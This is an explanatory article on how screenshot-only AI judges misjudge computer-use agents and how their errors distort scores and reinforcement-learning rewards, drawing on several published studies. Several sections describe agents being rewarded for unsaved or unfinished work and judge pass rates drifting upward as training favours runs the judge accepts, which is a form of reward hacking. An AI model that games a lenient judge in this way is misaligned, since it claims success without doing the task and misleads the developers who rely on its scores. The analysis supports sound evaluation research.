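A score can be nearly right even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. In 100 runs by the 45% agent, the judge accepts about 15 failures and rejects about 11 successes, and the two errors largely cancel. They cancel exactly when the true success rate is about 53%. The judge overstates an agent's success rate below that point and understates it above.

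The judge also shrinks the differences between agents' scores. Recall minus the false positive rate is 0.471, so a true improvement of 10 points raises the reported score by only 4.7 points. The 10% agent and the 45% agent are 35 points apart, but their reported scores differ by only about 16 points.

In practice, the judge's error rates would probably change with the agent. An agent that succeeds on only 10% of tasks may often get stuck or run out of steps, and a judge can easily recognise such failures. If the judge accepted 10% of this agent's failures instead of 27.9%, the reported score would be 16.5%, not 33%. A stronger agent's failures may be harder to spot. If errors in OSWorld's scripts mean that the judge's real false positive rate is 21%, as the earlier correction allows, the weaker agent would score about 26%.

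### Correcting a reported score

Solving the formula for true success gives

true success = (reported success − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the OSWorld runs, this returns about 44%, as it must, because the error rates come from those same runs. A fairer test is to apply the OSWorld rates to the same judge's scores in the other two environments that Sun and colleagues used:

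| Environment | Reported success | Corrected with OSWorld's rates | Success according to the state checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 39% | 24% | 45% |
| ScienceBoard | 33% | 11% | 24% |

Both corrections make the estimate worse. The judge's error rates differed between environments, even though the judge, its model and the agent's model stayed the same.

Even with the right error rates, the correction magnifies chance variation. With 361 runs, a reported score near 49% has a 95% margin of about 5 points either way. Dividing by 0.471 widens the margin to about 11 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. The margin grows as recall and the false positive rate get closer. If they are equal, the judge accepts the same share of successes and failures, so its score doesn't depend on how often the agent succeeds.

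The formula can also return impossible answers. With the OSWorld rates, a reported score of 20% would give a true success rate of −17%, and the earlier attempt to correct GPT-5's score gave more than 100%. Such a result means that the rates don't fit the agent or that the sample is too small. The rates can be wrong even when the result is plausible, as the 11% for ScienceBoard illustrates. To correct a score reliably, a developer needs reference labels for a random sample of that agent's own runs on those tasks.

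### How verdicts become training signals

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to train an agent in two ways. They can train the agent to imitate the runs the judge accepted. With the 10% agent in the first table, 77% of those runs would be failures. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and receives a reward for each run, typically 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat the actions in runs that earned high rewards.

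A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the attempt's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose an agent attempts the spreadsheet task from the first section eight times. In two runs it enters the right formula and saves it, in four it enters the right formula but doesn't save it, and in two it enters a visibly wrong formula. A state check rewards only the two runs with the right formula saved, while a judge that always accepts correct but unsaved work rewards six.

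| Attempts | Advantage from the state check | Advantage from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with the formula saved | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 with the formula unsaved | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 2 with a wrong formula | −0.58 | −1.73 |

The agent still learns from the judge's rewards to enter the right formula. But the rewards encourage closing without saving as much as saving, and the agent closes without saving twice as often. Once the agent stops making visible mistakes, all eight attempts earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. The agent then learns nothing more from this task, even if it never saves.

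Suppose instead that the judge errs at its OSWorld rates, but at random, regardless of what the agent did. Saved runs then receive an average reward of 0.75 and unsaved runs 0.28. The agent still gets more reward for saving, but it needs more attempts to learn to save because the difference is smaller and the rewards are noisy.

The overall false positive rate can't distinguish these two judges. If 27.9% of all failures are unsaved work, a judge that accepts all of those failures and no others also has a false positive rate of 27.9%. This argument is based on how the training method works, and experiments are needed to measure how much such errors matter in practice.

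### Choosing what the judge sees

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, trained agents with GRPO using only a screenshot judge's verdicts. GPT-4o wrote the training tasks, and the judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B. To choose the judge's inputs, they labelled a sample of runs by hand and measured several versions of the judge. They then trained an agent with each version and tested it on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC. The published rates fit a sample with 47 successful runs:

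| What the judge receives | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Agent's success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 29 of 47 | 25 | 53.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 35 of 47 | 44 | 44.3% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, judged four times | 24 of 47 | 15 | 61.5% | 27.2% |

In the last version, the judge gave a reward only if all four verdicts were "success". A version that used only the final screenshot accepted 19 successes and 21 failures. Yang and colleagues report that training with it also led to low success.

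They conclude that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. The results support this, since the version with the highest recall produced the weakest agent in the table. But the three agents' success rates are within 3.2 points of each other, and repeated tests of a single model on the full benchmark had a standard deviation of about one point, so the evidence is suggestive at best. A low false positive rate is also not enough. The WebRL judge that Shi and colleagues tested accepted no failures but rejected nearly every success. If it supplied the rewards, every attempt in almost every group would score zero, and the agent would learn almost nothing.

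Asking the judge four times mainly removes random errors. If the judge accepts a particular failed run half the time, it accepts that run in all four independent verdicts only 6% of the time. If it accepts unsaved work 95% of the time, it still does so in all four verdicts 81% of the time. The judge's instructions may even encourage it to accept unsaved work. In their worked example, the agent must save emails to a Google Drive folder, and the minimum evidence of success is a visible saving action.

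On the full OSWorld benchmark, the complete training procedure raised the agent's success rate from 17.7% to 20.2%. Its success on feasible tasks rose from 11.3% to 15.8%, but it became worse at recognising impossible ones. The published rates imply that it handled about 27 of the 30 impossible tasks correctly before training and about 21 afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge may know too little about the software to recognise an impossible task, and that false positives may make the agent overconfident. Either could produce the kind of systematic error described above. They had already added impossible tasks to the training set to reduce the problem. In the three-application test, leaving those tasks out lowered success on impossible tasks from 41.3% to 22.1%.

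### Correcting the reward

The score correction also works on individual rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, replace each verdict, 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (verdict − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

With the OSWorld rates from the first example, the correction gives an accepted run a reward of 1.53 and a rejected run a reward of −0.59. Averaged over the judge's random errors, successful runs then receive 1 and failed runs receive 0. But an accepted run receives 1.53 whether or not its work was saved. The correction removes the average bias but does not separate failures that the judge always accepts from real successes.

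In GRPO, this correction would have no effect if the rates were the same for the whole group, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Sumyk and Kosovan used another method, Proximal Policy Optimization, in which the scale of the rewards can affect training. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. They estimated its error rates for each operating system on tasks that they kept out of training, then trained one agent per system:

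| Benchmark | Success before training | After training on raw verdicts | After training on corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Even the raw verdicts improved the agent on all three benchmarks, so a judge with a very limited view can still provide a useful reward. The correction added 1.4 to 8.5 points. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much of that gain would recur. It also does not compare these agents with one trained using state checks.

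### Screenshot rewards compared with state checks

*SeekJudge* makes the direct comparison. It trains agents on OSWorld tasks with rewards from either the benchmark's state checks or one of three judges that see only the recording, then scores all of them with state checks on held-out tasks. The paper's own judge, a 9-billion-parameter model, turns the recording into a text timeline and opens one screenshot at a time to answer specific questions. The other two are CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots together, and OS-Themis, which checks a run in several stages. Two agent models each trained separately on Chrome, the presentation program Impress, and operating-system tasks. The table gives their average success on the held-out tasks:

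| Source of the reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| State checks | 22.9% | 30.2% | 26.5% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% |

Agents trained with the SeekJudge reward scored 3.3 points higher than those trained with state checks. Agents trained with the other two judges scored lower than the state-check agents, by 1.7 points with CUAJudge and 2.4 points with the other judge. The paper estimates a standard error of 1.15 points for such differences, so the CUAJudge result could easily be due to chance.

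The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the judge can see, because state checks, CUAJudge and OS-Themis gave pass-or-fail rewards, while SeekJudge gave a graded score that also reflected the quality of individual steps. In one test that removed this advantage, using UI-TARS on Impress tasks, a pass-or-fail reward from SeekJudge led to 35.9% success, compared with 30.4% for state checks. This test was a single pair of runs, and the difference is only about twice its expected random variation.

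SeekJudge also depended on state checks. A small model converts its detailed scores into a reward, and the researchers fitted that model to about 1,000 runs labelled by OSWorld's scripts. A version fitted to other collections still beat state checks on the Impress tasks, with 36.5% success, but one of those collections also uses scripted labels.

Each domain had only 12 to 24 training tasks, so an agent could learn to satisfy particular scripts without getting better at similar tasks. Consistent with this, agents trained with state checks had the highest average success on the training tasks but not on the held-out ones. The reported test scores are averages over five points during training, so they partly reflect how early an agent improved.

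The experiment shows that a screenshot-only reward can match or beat state checks on this mix of tasks. But none of these results is broken down by whether the screenshots showed the deciding evidence, so they can't show whether agents learned to leave work unsaved.

### When the judge and the state check drift apart

While Qwen3-VL-8B was training, both the judge and the state check scored every run. Over the 75 training steps, their pass rates changed as follows, in percentage points:

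| Judge supplying the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the state check's pass rate | Judge's rate minus state check's, start | Judge's rate minus state check's, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

At first, CUAJudge accepted fewer runs than the state check. By the end it accepted far more, and the state check confirmed only about a sixth of the improvement that CUAJudge reported.

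Fixed error rates can't explain this. Under the score formula, the judge's pass rate would rise by the true improvement multiplied by the difference between recall and the false positive rate, and that difference is never more than 1. If the state checks are right, the judge's pass rate could therefore never rise faster than the state checks' pass rate, but with all three judges it did. The overall error rates must have changed as the agent learned, probably because training favoured the kinds of runs that the judge accepts. Some of the gap may also be finished work that the state checks reject. A correction based on error rates measured before training would miss the change in those rates.

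A judge's accuracy on old recordings didn't predict how far its pass rate would drift from the state check's. CUAJudge scored higher than OS-Themis on all three of the paper's collections of recorded runs, but its pass rate drifted much further. Errors that are rare in old recordings can become common once an agent is rewarded for them.

More screenshots may make some judges more lenient. In a separate test, the researchers gave CUAJudge the one screenshot that decided each case, then added others from the same run. Precision fell from 56% to 45%, while recall rose slightly. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect, so the cause seems to be the competing content rather than the length of the input. Yang and colleagues got better results with all the screenshots than with only the last one, but the last screenshot doesn't always contain the deciding evidence.

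### Training with an inspecting judge

Shi and colleagues tested whether their inspecting judge, the Interactive Reward Agent, could replace OSWorld's scripts during training. An agent trained with rewards from the scripts reached 34.9% success on OSWorld. A second agent, trained on the same tasks with the judge's rewards, reached 34.0%, a difference of about three tasks. A third agent trained on automatically generated tasks, for which no scripts existed, and reached 33.5%.

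The judge ran on Qwen3.6, and despite its errors in the earlier tests, the agent trained with it nearly matched the one trained with scripts. However, the paper lists only these three results and gives no score for the agent before training, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The experiment also included no agent trained on screenshot verdicts, so it can't show whether inspecting the machine made the reward better for training.
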